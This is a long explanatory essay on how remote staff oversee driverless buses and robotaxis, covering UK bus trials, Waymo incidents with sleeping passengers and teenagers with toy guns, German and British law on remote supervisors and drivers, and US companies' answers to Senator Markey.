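British trials of automated buses have kept staff on board, so they offer only indirect evidence of how passengers would feel without staff. In the CAVForth trial, the bus company Stagecoach ran full-size automated buses between Ferrytoll and Edinburgh Park from 2023 until early 2025. One employee sat in the cab to supervise the driving and another dealt with passengers. Lynch (2025), president of the bus and coach industry body CPT, reported, without giving figures, that customers "felt uneasy about personal security without support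 from staff on board". Since every bus had two staff, these passengers were presumably describing how they expected to feel.

A smaller trial in Oxfordshire in 2023, called Mi-Link, ran a 15-seat minibus around a business park and later to a railway station. For *Passenger Experiences Onboard the Mi-Link Autonomous Bus Services* (2024), Adeel, Gangoiti and colleagues surveyed 119 passengers on the station route. Of the 115 who answered the question, 88% agreed that they felt safe because there was a human operator on board.

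That figure mostly reflects concern about driving, so it supports keeping staff less strongly than it appears to. In interviews, passengers said the operator reassured them because they had often seen operators take control quickly. For that reason, some would not have felt comfortable without one. Better software could therefore remove much of this worry without making anyone feel safer from other passengers. The survey was also unlikely to find much fear of other passengers, since the buses ran in the daytime and mainly carried people travelling between the business park and the station.

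Mi-Link also did not test what happens to a driver's other duties. *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project* (Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst, 2024) reports that the operators kept all the normal duties of a British bus driver, including helping passengers with accessibility needs. A colleague usually rode with them and gave passengers information.

Keeping an attendant who doesn't drive would preserve most of the judgement about passengers, but also most of the cost. Lynch says drivers are comfortably the biggest expense of running a bus, and suggests that services without them could make more evening and rural routes viable. He also thinks that riding an ordinary-looking bus with no driver late at night or in a rural area feels different from riding a modern pod at an airport. If he is right on both points, the evening and rural routes that would gain most from removing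 staff are also where passengers would miss them most.

Attendants could divide their time between vehicles. A transport operator told Knightley and Avis that staff patrol London's driverless Docklands Light Railway and deter bad behaviour. Patrols would cost less than an attendant on every bus, but a passenger who collapses between visits would still depend on a camera or other passengers.

### Passengers who fall asleep

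Sleeping passengers show most clearly what a robotaxi service loses without a driver. Carlson and Lung (2026), in *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls*, describe Ditto Kasendar, who fell asleep in a Waymo car in Los Angeles on the way home from a birthday party. A remote assistant repeatedly tried to wake him through the speakers and eventually called 911. He woke when firefighters opened the door, nearly an hour after his six-minute trip ended.

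Emergency crews in Austin call these passengers "sleepers". The city recorded 99 911 calls about them in Waymo's first nine months there, or about one every three days. TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* quotes Austin officials as saying that San Francisco had 250 such calls in 2025. San Francisco would not release its figure, and the companies don't publish theirs.

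Remote staff can see the passenger through the cabin cameras, speak to them and listen for an answer. If the passenger doesn't respond, company procedures often require staff to call 911. If staff cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the case as a possible heart attack. Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service, said that only about 3% of these calls end with a trip to hospital. At that rate, about three of the 99 calls in Austin would have ended with one.

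A taxi driver would probably have turned round at the end of the trip, spoken loudly to Kasendar and then shaken his shoulder. Since he woke when the firefighters arrived, this would very likely have woken him within a minute or so. A driver who got no response could have checked whether he was breathing and told the dispatcher. If his heart had stopped, the dispatcher could have talked the driver through chest compressions, which remote staff cannot give.

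The remote response was excessive for a man who was asleep, and it would have been dangerously slow if his heart had stopped. Yet the rule to call 911 is hard to fault on its own, because remote staff cannot safely assume that an unresponsive person is only asleep. A driver who has carried many drunk passengers might make that assumption about someone who has had a stroke. Calling every time gets help to the few who are ill, but it also sends crews to many who aren't.

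The city bears much of that burden. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told the reporters that a company has less incentive to solve a problem when someone else takes responsibility for it. Waymo could send one of its roadside crews to knock on the window when a camera clearly shows a passenger breathing. A sensor that detected breathing would also help dispatchers decide which calls to treat as possible heart attacks.

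Remote help works better when the passenger is awake. In December 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco detected "unusual activity" in the cabin, and a remote assistant called to check on the passenger, who was giving birth on the way to hospital. The assistant contacted 911. David Margines, a Waymo product director, argues that such support can be safer than a driver who may not know what to do. His argument is plausible for passengers who can answer questions but weaker for those who can't, since even an untrained driver can try to shake a passenger awake.

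### Toy guns in San Mateo

Remote staff can also misjudge what they see in the cabin. On 6 July 2026, two 15-year-olds in San Mateo, California, were drinking in a moving Waymo car and firing toy guns out of it. The guns fired soft, water-filled pellets. The Next Web's *A Waymo called the cops on two teens* (2026) reports that Waymo's remote staff noticed, called 911 and had the car pull over. A police spokesperson quoted by InsideEVs said the staff told the teenagers that the car was having trouble, which kept them inside while officers got into position.

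A police spokesperson told the public broadcaster NPR that officers had received a report of a "firearm" being shot from a moving vehicle, so they carried out a high-risk stop and then released the teenagers to their parents. Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026) carries NPR's account. Waymo did not answer NPR's questions, so the police are the main source for what its staff saw and said.

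A driver a metre away might have recognised the guns as toys from their sound or from a pellet on the seat. The driver could then have told the teenagers to stop, made them get out of the car or phoned their parents. But a driver who thought the guns were real would have been in danger and might have panicked, whereas the remote staff could decide without fearing for their own safety.

Waymo's written procedure leaves agents little room for a milder response to minor offences. If Rider Support observes potentially criminal behaviour by a passenger during a trip, the agent "will end the trip" and "will call 911". This could apply to a 20-year-old with a can of beer as well as somebody with a gun. The procedure for medical events is looser, since agents contact 911 "if emergency services need to be dispatched". Agents may use more judgement in practice than the text suggests, and the company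 could easily add a spoken warning for minor cases.

Cameras can also record behaviour that a remote agent chooses to overlook, and the recording can reach the police later. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, compares the cameras to a taxi driver's rear-view mirror and thinks some supervision is reasonable, but a driver who decides to ignore a passenger's beer usually leaves no evidence of it.

### Leniency and consistency

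A driver's leniency depends on the driver and the passenger. One driver waives the fare for a student in a school uniform but refuses a man in dirty clothes who has further to walk. Another waits for people running to catch the bus unless it is late. Passengers who lose out because of a driver's prejudice can rarely prove it, because the driver doesn't have to give a reason and nobody writes the decision down.

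Remote support makes such differences easier to find. Waymo creates a record of every contact with Rider Support and sorts it by type of problem, partly so that agents can give "uniform and consistent" help. A manager or regulator could use these records to check whether agents treat similar passengers alike. The filing contains no results from such a check, and agents who see and hear passengers can be prejudiced too. Agents can also treat passengers consistently but badly if they follow a bad rule, such as calling the police on everyone.

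Passengers with guide dogs, for example, can benefit from a firm rule. A taxi driver who dislikes dogs can pretend not to have seen the passenger and drive on. Waymo accepts service animals without notice or paperwork, and no driver is there to refuse. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the regulator's decision on the filing, lists the National Federation of the Blind of California and the LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired among 29 supporters of Waymo's expansion. Both groups have ties to Waymo, which names the LightHouse and the national federation among the organisations it works with, but they also represent people with direct experience of taxis with human drivers.

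Rules on age are harder to apply well. Waymo's account holders in California must be at least 18, and younger passengers need an adult account holder with them. In May 2026, CPUC staff asked how the company keeps unaccompanied minors out of its cars. They approved its plan in August, after Waymo described its age requirements, detection in the vehicle and procedures for dealing with a minor it finds. The rule protects a ten-year-old who has borrowed a parent's phone, but it also bars a 17-year-old who has missed the last bus. A taxi driver might take the 17-year-old home because it is late.

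Kasendar liked the predictability. "With humans you don't know what's going to happen," he told the reporters, and said the episode had made him more likely to use Waymo. He paid only the original $8 fare despite keeping the car an extra hour, so a service without drivers can still be lenient about fares.

Remote supervision is much less able to help passengers who need physical assistance. Waymo's app offers wheelchair users a ride in a partner company's accessible van, which has a trained human driver.

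## Laws that define the remote person's powers in Germany and Britain

Most traffic rules apply to drivers. If a vehicle has no driver, somebody else has to decide when it may depart from a rule, for instance by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down van. In Germany, a qualified person outside the vehicle, called the technical supervisor, makes that decision. Britain has not created such a role. Its law makes companies responsible for how their driverless vehicles behave and largely leaves them to decide whether software or a remote employee handles situations like the broken-down van.

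### How the German system works

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in regular service since 2021, when parliament added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, chooses an operating area, which a public authority must approve.

Within that area, the vehicle must be able to drive without a driver or constant monitoring, and must obey the traffic rules by itself. If it could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must enter a minimal risk condition, which the Act defines as standing still in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. It must then suggest manoeuvres that would let it continue, and send the technical supervisor the data needed to judge them.

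The supervisor is a natural person (a human being, not a company) who can release a manoeuvre, which permits the vehicle to carry it out by itself, or deactivate the driving function, which puts the vehicle into the minimal risk condition. Passengers can also deactivate the function. If the vehicle cannot cope for some other reason, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre without waiting for the vehicle to suggest one.

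Supervisors have both the power and the duty to release a manoeuvre. They must assess what the vehicle proposes and release it if the data allow an assessment and the manoeuvre does not endanger road safety. The government's original bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), included neither the explicit duty to assess nor the condition about road safety. Read literally, it would have obliged a supervisor with adequate data to release whatever the vehicle proposed. The final version leaves room for judgement, but it does not let supervisors refuse a safe manoeuvre merely because waiting is less likely to get them into trouble.

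In a memorandum attached to the bill, the government said it needed a responsible person partly to comply with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. It read the treaty as requiring that someone be able to deactivate the system, either from inside the vehicle or from any distance outside it. The government ruled out giving the role to an institution because the institution's internal organisation might interfere with the supervisor's duties. One supervisor may oversee several vehicles if they can still perform their duties for each, and the Act sets no maximum.

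Supervisors do not have to watch the vehicles. The memorandum describes their task as an *Evidenzkontrolle*, roughly, a check prompted by evident signals. German law therefore relies on the software to detect when a person is needed, as Waymo does with its remote assistants.

### Whether a released manoeuvre may break a rule

Read together, the Act's provisions allow a supervisor to set aside a traffic rule, although none does so expressly. When the vehicle could continue only by breaking the law, it stops and has to propose ways to continue. Those proposals necessarily involve at least an apparent breach, so the supervisor's power to release them would be useless if they had to comply with every rule.

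According to the memorandum in the Deutscher Bundestag paper, one of the supervisor's tasks is to approve manoeuvres that would normally break a rule but are permissible in the specific situation. Examples are using the oncoming lane to get round a crashed vehicle and passing a traffic light that a fault has left stuck on red. A supervisor may also let a vehicle drive slowly from the hard shoulder to the next lay-by so that passengers can get out.

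The government also discussed a case almost identical to that of the van, in which an obstacle blocks one lane of a two-lane road with a solid line or a ban on overtaking. Human drivers pass it one after another, checking for oncoming traffic and making allowances for each other. The government expected that automated vehicles would not at first be able to resolve every such situation alone, and gave the supervisor the job of assessing the manoeuvre. The vehicle must still handle problems that arise and need solving within moments while it is moving.

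It is less clear why a released manoeuvre is lawful. The release itself may make it lawful, or the supervisor may merely be recognising an exception that a driver could also have relied on. There is some support for both views in the memorandum, which describes the supervisor as releasing the manoeuvre "as permissible" but elsewhere describes such breaches as only supposed.

The difference matters when a supervisor makes a mistake. German law has a general defence of necessity for minor offences, but it applies only when something important is in danger. An ambulance stuck in the queue could meet that test, while a few minutes' delay probably could not. If supervisors needed this defence to authorise the van manoeuvre, they could seldom do what the government evidently wanted. The Act is therefore better read as letting them authorise it for convenience too, although it does not expressly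 protect a supervisor who judges wrongly.

Bitkom, an association of more than 2,300 digital companies, argues in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that there is considerable legal uncertainty because no specific provision treats the automated driving system (ADS) or the supervisor as equivalent to a human driver. If a driverless vehicle crosses a solid line without good reason, it is not obvious who has committed the driver's offence.

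### The van under German law

More detailed duties appear in an ordinance, Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). Taken together with the Act, they lead to the following steps when a driverless car meets the van:

1. The software concludes that every way past the van crosses the solid line. The car enters the minimal risk condition and switches on its hazard lights.
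2. The car alerts the supervisor, proposes one or more manoeuvres and sends data about the scene.
3. The supervisor contacts any passengers immediately. Before letting the car leave the minimal risk condition, the supervisor must investigate what triggered it and whether it was necessary, and record the result.
4. The supervisor decides whether the data are good enough and whether passing the van would endanger road safety. If the data are adequate and the manoeuvre is safe, the supervisor must release it.
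5. The car passes the van by itself, choosing its own moment and speed.
6. The keeper stores data about the event, including the time of the release, the car's position and speed, the latency and any commands sent from outside.

This procedure is slower than a driver's glance past the van. A car without conventional controls may leave the minimal risk condition only when the supervisor initiates it. If the van drives off after ten seconds, a driver would follow it, but the car has to wait until the supervisor has investigated and recorded why it stopped. Waymo's cars, by contrast, resolve most of their requests for help before anyone answers.

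Much therefore depends on when the software classifies the van as blocking the road, and the Act does not set a time. If a programmer sets a 30-second wait, the car avoids many needless stops of this kind, but it also makes the request later when the van really has broken down.

The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre that the car has not proposed, such as creeping forward to see past the van. The car must check whether the manoeuvre would endanger anyone and refuse if it would. This check does not cover legality, so the car and the supervisor share responsibility for safety, but the supervisor alone judges whether to make an exception to the rule. Majstorović and Diermeyer's path-planning system divides the work similarly.

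This division can fail at traffic lights. A supervisor may mistake a slow red light for a broken one and tell the car to go. If the junction looks empty, the required check will not stop the car. The danger may appear only when someone with a green light arrives, as the moped rider did in San Francisco.

Under the ordinance, if a vehicle in the minimal risk condition endangers the safety and flow of traffic, for example by blocking an ambulance, the keeper or supervisor must have it removed from the road immediately, and the supervisor can investigate afterwards. This seems to mean towing, because the provision refers to the vehicle being transported away. Letting the car drive past the van would usually be quicker, and it would be odd if the supervisor had to finish an investigation first. The wording doesn't settle whether they must, which is unfortunate in a rule for emergencies.

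The same ordinance requires vehicles to recognise emergency vehicles and police officers' signals. A car that did both would avoid some of the trouble that robotaxis caused in Austin and San Francisco. But the requirement does not prove that vehicles can recognise an improvised wave through smoke. Bitkom wants clearer rules for how first responders at the scene deal with a vehicle or its remote supervisor, and it recommends California's protocol as a model.

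### Who can be a supervisor

Under the rules of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, a technical supervisor must have a degree or a state-certified technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. The supervisor also needs training from the vehicle's manufacturer and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. A supervisor may have no more than three penalty points, whereas an ordinary driver in Germany loses their licence at eight.

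An engineering qualification helps someone understand a faulty sensor, but it does little to help them judge whether the van's driver is about to step into the road. The driving licence is more relevant to that judgement, and so would be knowledge of the local streets, which the ordinance does not require.

Supervisors may delegate work to helpers, who need at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade but no degree. Helpers must complete the manufacturer's training at least once a year, which ends in a practical test with simulated malfunctions. They may release manoeuvres if they hold the right licence. An experienced bus driver could therefore decide whether to pass the van while an engineer holds the legal role. This combination is sensible, but it makes the engineering requirement look more like a condition for running a control room than for judging traffic.

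Under these rules, supervisors cannot steer the vehicle from their desks. Manual driving by remote control is allowed only at walking pace and from at most six metres away. Anyone driving it faster must sit inside. If a supervisor cannot solve a problem by releasing or specifying a manoeuvre, somebody has to travel to the vehicle.

The keeper must provide suitable rooms and computer systems, and is generally liable in civil law for the fault of a supervisor it has appointed, according to the government's memorandum. The ordinance's own list of fines covers offences such as operating a vehicle without approval, but not a supervisor's releasing a dangerous manoeuvre or keeping a vehicle waiting for no reason. The duty to release a safe manoeuvre may therefore be weaker in practice than it looks.

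German authorities can find out how often supervisors step in, because the Act, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, lets them demand the number and times of released manoeuvres when they need this data for their work. The federal motor transport authority may ask for the supervisor's name and qualifications. People with legal claims after an accident can also request relevant data.

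The data list mentions releases but not refusals. An authority could easily count how often supervisors let vehicles cross a line, but it would have to use other data to work out how often a vehicle waited when it could safely have gone. Regulators who looked only at releases might encourage supervisors to be too cautious.

### Should a company be able to hold the role?

In February 2026, Bitkom proposed that a company should be able to serve as technical supervisor instead of a natural person, with employees carrying out the tasks in its name. The association cites Britain's plans for licensed operators as a model and argues that this arrangement would make large fleets easier to run. It also wants the fleet operator to have the main responsibility for daily operation, because the operator controls monitoring, interventions and maintenance.

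This fits how control rooms work, because the company, not the individual supervisor, controls the staffing, the queue of requests and the screens. An engineer made responsible for the whole arrangement might have a legal duty without the power to fulfil it.

In 2021 the German government worried that an institution's internal organisation might interfere with the supervisor's duties, and that concern is still valid. A company could tell staff to answer every request within ten seconds, or never to approve crossing a line, and no individual would have an independent legal duty to object. Parliament could avoid this by making the company responsible for staffing and equipment while keeping a named person responsible for each release. Bitkom's proposal would allow this, because people would still perform the tasks.

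Bitkom also argues that a general academic qualification does not show that someone can work safely with a particular ADS, and that the requirement excludes capable staff. The first point is convincing, but the second is weaker because helpers without degrees can already do much of the work. Bitkom's argument about the content of the job can be right even though the companies it represents would save money under looser rules. The ordinance as amended in May 2026 still requires a natural person with a technical qualification.

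Another Bitkom proposal could unintentionally remove traffic obstruction from the approval test for driverless vehicles. At present, the authority may approve a driverless vehicle only if its operation impairs neither the safety nor the flow of traffic and endangers nobody's life or health. Bitkom would replace this absolute wording with the "absence of unreasonable risk", a standard term in vehicle safety. The change is reasonable as far as safety goes, because no vehicle is free of risk. But a car that waits 20 minutes behind a van poses little risk and still obstructs traffic. If Parliament wanted such waits to count in approval decisions, it would need to keep the reference to traffic flow.

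Bitkom says German companies have been slow to move from testing to regular service. During tests, a technical supervisor must be present on site, and someone there must be able to override the vehicle. Germany's rules for remote judgement have therefore had less practical use than their detail suggests. Bitkom wants to allow tests without anyone on board, partly because passengers behave differently when no staff are there, which is a good reason to hold such tests eventually.

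### Remote drivers in Germany

A separate German ordinance, the *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung*, has allowed remote driving on public roads since 1 December 2025, in a five-year trial. Companies need approval for the vehicles and for the area where they operate. The technical conditions focus on the connection, since the vehicle must be able to stop itself safely if the link fails.

The remote driver is legally the vehicle's driver, with a driver's discretion and duties. A remote driver whose vehicle is behind the van decides whether crossing the line is justified, as they would in the driver's seat, without waiting for software to propose the manoeuvre or for anyone to approve it. They can be fined if they are wrong.

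A technical supervisor and a remote driver in neighbouring control rooms could therefore send cars round the same van under different rules. The supervisor has an official procedure for approving an apparent breach. The remote driver may steer, which the supervisor may not, but has no special permission to break a rule. If the manoeuvre turns out to be unjustified, the remote driver is in a clearer but worse legal position than the supervisor.

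The remote driver also needs a good connection throughout the manoeuvre, whereas the supervisor needs one only until the car has received the release. If the supervisor's link fails after that, the car must enter the minimal risk condition, possibly halfway round the van, but its software can still choose where to stop. A remotely driven car must also stop safely if its link fails, and may have less capable software for doing so. German law gives the remote driver more freedom in the task that depends more on the connection, which is a good reason for a limited trial.

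### Who counts as a driver in Britain

The Law Commission advised the British government on remote driving in 2023. It found that existing law neither expressly required a driver to be in the vehicle nor completely prevented remote driving. It proposed to treat a person as a driver if they do any one of three things:

- steer the vehicle
- brake, release a brake or accelerate
- monitor the vehicle or the road with a view to immediate intervention that is critical for safety.

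Courts already set a low threshold for what counts as driving. In one case, a drunk man sat in the driving seat and released the parking brake, and the car rolled 30 feet. The steering was locked and the key was not in the ignition, but the court convicted him of driving under the influence of alcohol. In 2018, a man pleaded guilty to dangerous driving after he set a driver assistance system to 40 mph on a motorway and moved to the passenger seat.

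Some developers objected that a person who only releases a brake should not have all the duties of a driver. The Commission replied that, without this rule, a system might need human help to drive safely while nobody was legally responsible for driving it. This is a strong reason to make somebody responsible, but not necessarily an employee whose only control is a button. The Commission itself wanted to shift much of the responsibility to companies.

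Under the proposal, a remote assistant who only advises an authorised vehicle to carry out a manoeuvre is not a driver. The assistant could therefore suggest a path round the van, and the vehicle would decide whether and how to follow it. The Commission notes that European Union rules give remote staff a similar role. Staff may confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary vehicle proposes or, after a vehicle has stopped to minimise risk, ask it to move to a nearby place at no more than 6 km/h.

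Advice is hard to distinguish from control. TRL told the Commission that advising a vehicle to make an emergency stop looks much like braking. Oxbotica, a developer of self-driving software, pointed out that modern cars put electronics between the pedals and the brakes, so even a driver on board only "advises" the car in a sense. The Commission accepted that the distinction is a matter of fact and degree for the courts. Shi and colleagues' test, which is based on where the human input enters the software, might help a court decide, but it would not be binding.

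Someone who watches a vehicle for danger can also count as its driver. An employee may follow a vehicle on a screen to plan its route or notice that it has been stuck behind a van for five minutes. But if the vehicle depends on the employee to press a stop button before it hits somebody, the employee is a driver even if they never touch a steering wheel. This prevents companies from calling a vehicle self-driving when it relies on constant human attention. It may also lead cautious companies to avoid employing people to watch, although such people could notice problems that the software misses.

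### Fault, failed connections and operators abroad

A remote person's criminal liability depends heavily on whether they are driving or assisting. The Law Commission counted 81 offences that can apply to drivers, including careless driving and failures to check loads or tyres. A negligent assistant mainly risks prosecution under health and safety law, which is rarely used against individual employees, or for gross negligence manslaughter, which requires exceptionally bad conduct. The Commission saw no need for new offences to cover mistakes such as labelling an obstacle as a plastic bag when the bag contains concrete.

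A remote driver who crosses the centre line in front of an oncoming car could face a charge of careless driving, while a remote assistant who approves the same manoeuvre probably would not. Some difference in liability is fair because the assistant has less control. But if the vehicle relied on the assistant's answer because its software had low confidence in the manoeuvre, the difference in control may be much smaller than the difference in liability.

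Because connections can fail through no fault of the driver, the Commission proposed a defence for remote drivers who work for a licensed company. They would be not guilty if a competent and careful remote driver in the same circumstances, including the same signal and workstation, however poor, would not have known about the problem or would not have avoided the offence. Once the driver had raised enough evidence for the defence, prosecutors would have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

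Suppose the picture freezes just after a remote driver has pulled out to pass the van. If the connection had been good until then, a careful driver would probably have done the same, and the defence should succeed. If the picture had been freezing for several minutes, a careful driver would not have pulled out, and the defence would probably fail. It would probably also fail if the driver overlooked a clear warning on the screen.

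The Commission wanted regulators to examine the company whenever such a defence succeeded. The company chooses the network and the workstation, and without that examination a defence based on poor equipment would leave nobody to blame. The Commission also recommended that an injured person's compensation not depend on proving whether software or a human was driving.

The Commission recommended banning remote driving from outside Great Britain until an international agreement settles accountability and enforcement. British police would have difficulty prosecuting a remote driver in another country. The recommendation did not treat assistants as drivers, so a company could presumably still ask an assistant abroad whether to pass the van. Waymo uses overseas assistants, so the distinction could affect many jobs.

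The Commission proposed a ban on remote driving beyond the driver's line of sight, to last until parliament passed a full licensing law. The ban would not apply if there was a safety driver on board or the company had a special order from the government. To get an order, the company would have to make a safety case covering matters such as the communication network, staff attention and what happens when the connection fails.

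### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers self-driving vehicles and does not include the Commission's proposed defence for remote drivers. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. This definition closely follows the Commission's advice and separates people who assist from people who drive.

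Before the British government authorises a vehicle, it must be satisfied that the vehicle can travel safely and legally. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average driver. The German ordinance requires tests that can show a vehicle is safer than vehicles with human drivers, but it does not specify how good those drivers are.

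Under the Act, a vehicle travels legally if its risk of committing a "traffic infraction" is acceptably low, even if it sometimes breaks a rule. A traffic infraction is broadly something that would be an offence or lead to a penalty if a person had been driving. The Act does not give a remote person the power to approve an infraction in advance. A company must design its vehicles and procedures so that infractions are rare enough, and the regulator can act against the company after an infraction occurs.

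This may not matter for the van, because a driverless vehicle that stays within the Highway Code's exception for passing stationary vehicles should commit no infraction. Its software could decide alone, or a remote assistant could help it decide whether the van has really broken down. A German vehicle whose software classifies the manoeuvre as a breach has to stop and wait for a supervisor, so a clear exception in the traffic rules can save more time than a power to override them.

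Mounting the pavement to let an ambulance pass is a harder case, because the scope of the British emergency defence is uncertain. A remote assistant has no power to settle the question, so a cautious company might forbid the manoeuvre. In Germany, a supervisor could release or specify it if it endangered nobody, but it is unclear how much protection the release would give if a court later disagreed.

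The Act calls a journey in Britain "no-user-in-charge" if no one on board has to be ready to drive. Ministers can set up a licensing scheme for the companies that oversee such journeys. The licensed operator would be responsible for detecting and responding to problems, such as a vehicle stuck behind a van. A different company, usually the developer, may be responsible for how the vehicle drives. Regulators can order either company to put things right, and can fine it.

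Most of this depends on further regulations. In June 2025, the British government announced that pilots of driverless passenger services could begin in spring 2026, with full implementation of the Act in the second half of 2027, so the licensing scheme for operators is not due to be fully in force by late 2026. We therefore don't yet know how many staff an operator will need, how quickly they must answer or what training they must have, and these details will affect remote judgement more than the wording of the Act will.

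### How much judgement each system allows

The table compares the roles when a vehicle needs to depart from a rule. It shows the British operator's position as it will be if the licensing scheme goes ahead as planned.

| Role | What the person can decide | When the person decides | Who answers for a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German technical supervisor | Whether to release a manoeuvre that apparently breaks a rule, or specify another | Usually after the vehicle has stopped and sent a request | Generally the keeper in civil law; the supervisor's position under the traffic rules is unclear |
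| German remote driver | What any driver may decide | At any time while driving | The remote driver, as a driver |
| British remote driver | What any driver may decide | At any time while driving | The remote driver, without the special defence that the Law Commission proposed |
| British remote assistant | What to advise, within the company's procedures | When the company's system or procedures involve them | Mainly the companies responsible for the vehicle and the journey |

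Remote drivers keep the most legal discretion, but they also depend most on the screen and the connection. The German supervisor has the clearest authority to deal with a rule that serves no purpose, although the vehicle usually must stop first. British law gives companies more freedom to handle such cases without stopping the vehicle, but also more reason to forbid anything that might count as an infraction.

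The two countries also treat the reasons for a decision differently. In Germany, the supervisor must investigate and record why the vehicle stopped before it can leave the minimal risk condition. This lets others check the supervisor's judgement later, but it would be strange to require the same of a driver who waits ten seconds behind a van and then goes round it. When Britain writes the conditions for operators' licences, it could require less, for example a written reason only when a vehicle has broken a rule or blocked the road for several minutes.

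## Who answers for a remote decision in the United States

The United States has no national rule like Germany's, which leaves the decision about the van to a qualified person, or Britain's, which makes companies answer for it. Each state decides who is responsible for a driverless vehicle, and some state laws barely mention the people in the control room. The companies say that those people only advise and that the automated driving system (ADS) does the driving, so responsibility stays with the system.

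### The companies' position

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts obtained the fullest statements of this position by sending 14 questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026. All seven replied. Markey (2026) complained to Waymo that companies had published little about these staff, including whether they worked in the United States.

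Waymo told the senator that its automated driving system is responsible for "all real-time driving tasks and decision-making". Nuro called its software the only driver and operator of a vehicle in driverless mode. Motional wrote that it uses "Remote Vehicle Assistance", not what the senator called "Remote Assistance Operators", but its agents approve plans and suggest paths much as other companies' agents do.

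The companies' case rests on how the vehicles work. Most assistants cannot steer or brake. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if nobody answers a request, and all the companies say their vehicles will reject dangerous advice. Waymo adds that it does not design its requests to help a car avoid collisions in real time. On this view, an assistant is like a friend who phones a driver with directions, and the driver is still responsible for watching the road even if the directions are wrong.

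Waymo also cites an outside audit. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's remote assistance sites, watching training and daily operations. The auditors checked whether the agents' work met the definition of remote assistance, as opposed to remote driving, and confirmed that Waymo followed the AVSC's best practice. The audit is useful evidence that the agents do what Waymo says they do. But the best practice assumes that remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions, so following it does not show that an agent's wrong answer is harmless.

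### What the companies would not disclose

None of the seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey how often remote staff help their vehicles. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said the raw number of requests reveals little because the ADS resolves most of them before an agent answers. May Mobility argued that companies measure remote help differently, so comparisons could mislead. Markey's office concluded that the companies were hiding how autonomous their vehicles are.

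Waymo is right that raw requests are a poor measure of autonomy. But the senator also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan, and no company gave that figure. It would exclude requests that the ADS resolved by itself and show to what extent the assistants only advise.

Markey also asked about every crash or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. Motional was the only company to answer directly, and said there had been none. Nuro reported no at-fault incidents of any kind in 1.7 million miles. Zoox referred the senator to its public crash reports, and Tesla did not answer. Aurora repeated that its specialists only advise, but did not say whether their advice had contributed to a crash or near miss.

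May Mobility and Waymo treated the details as confidential. Waymo's letter is dated 17 February, five weeks after one of its agents wrongly told a car in Austin that there was no school bus with active signals. In March, the National Transportation Safety Board described the agent's part in that incident.

### Overseas staff and remote driving

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote assistants abroad. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines for outside contractors that Waymo supervises. They need a driving licence that the Philippine authorities recognise, a clean driving record and upper-intermediate English, and Waymo trains them on American road rules. At the other companies, assistants must hold an American licence, except for a few at Motional who cannot get one because of a physical disability.

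Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for an American one because the rules of the road differ between countries. They also differ between American states. The agent who misjudged the Texas school bus worked in Michigan, so being in the United States did not guarantee a correct answer. Training and testing agents on the rules of each city would address this concern better than a licence from another state.

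A remote assistant's location matters more after something has gone wrong, because an American court can summon an assistant in Michigan much more easily than one in the Philippines, and a state can suspend only its own licences. Markey's office also worries that foreign rather than American law may govern data and security at overseas centres.

Tesla gives its remote staff the most direct control. They can nudge a vehicle forwards or backwards, change its path and, as a last resort, drive it. They can take over only when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed vehicle without waiting for a first responder or a field crew.

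Markey's office found it especially worrying that Tesla did not say how often its remote staff intervene, because those staff may drive the vehicles. Yet responsibility is clearest when they do drive, since a person who steers and brakes is driving by any definition. Remote driving at walking pace could also help if a stopped robotaxi were blocking an ambulance.

Waymo has a more limited tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph with its steering at a fixed angle. Waymo says it has never used this tool outside training, and that nobody on its staff can start driving a car remotely. But an agent who moves a car this way is doing something very close to driving, even if only for a few metres.

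### Koopman's argument

In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman calls the companies' letters "really problematic" because they imply that remote operators have no responsibility for safety. His objection, which he had set out in an earlier essay on remote assistants, has three premises.

**Assistants make driving decisions.** Koopman says an assistant may have to decide what a police officer's gesture means, whose turn it is at a one-lane bridge, whether a shape is a person, and whether a vehicle can safely move after a crash. He also includes deciding when to break a traffic rule, for instance by entering the oncoming lane to get round an obstruction, as in the case of the van. The companies largely concede that assistants make such decisions. Aurora says its trucks request help in situations that "would benefit from a human's judgment", and May Mobility's agents can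 approve choices outside the vehicle's usual behaviour.

A remote worker's wrong answer can cause harm, although the companies say the vehicle will reject bad advice. A Waymo car entered a San Francisco junction on red after a remote worker's mistake, and a moped rider fell. The Austin school bus incident is a second case. These two cases refute the claim that bad advice can't cause harm, but they don't show how often it does.

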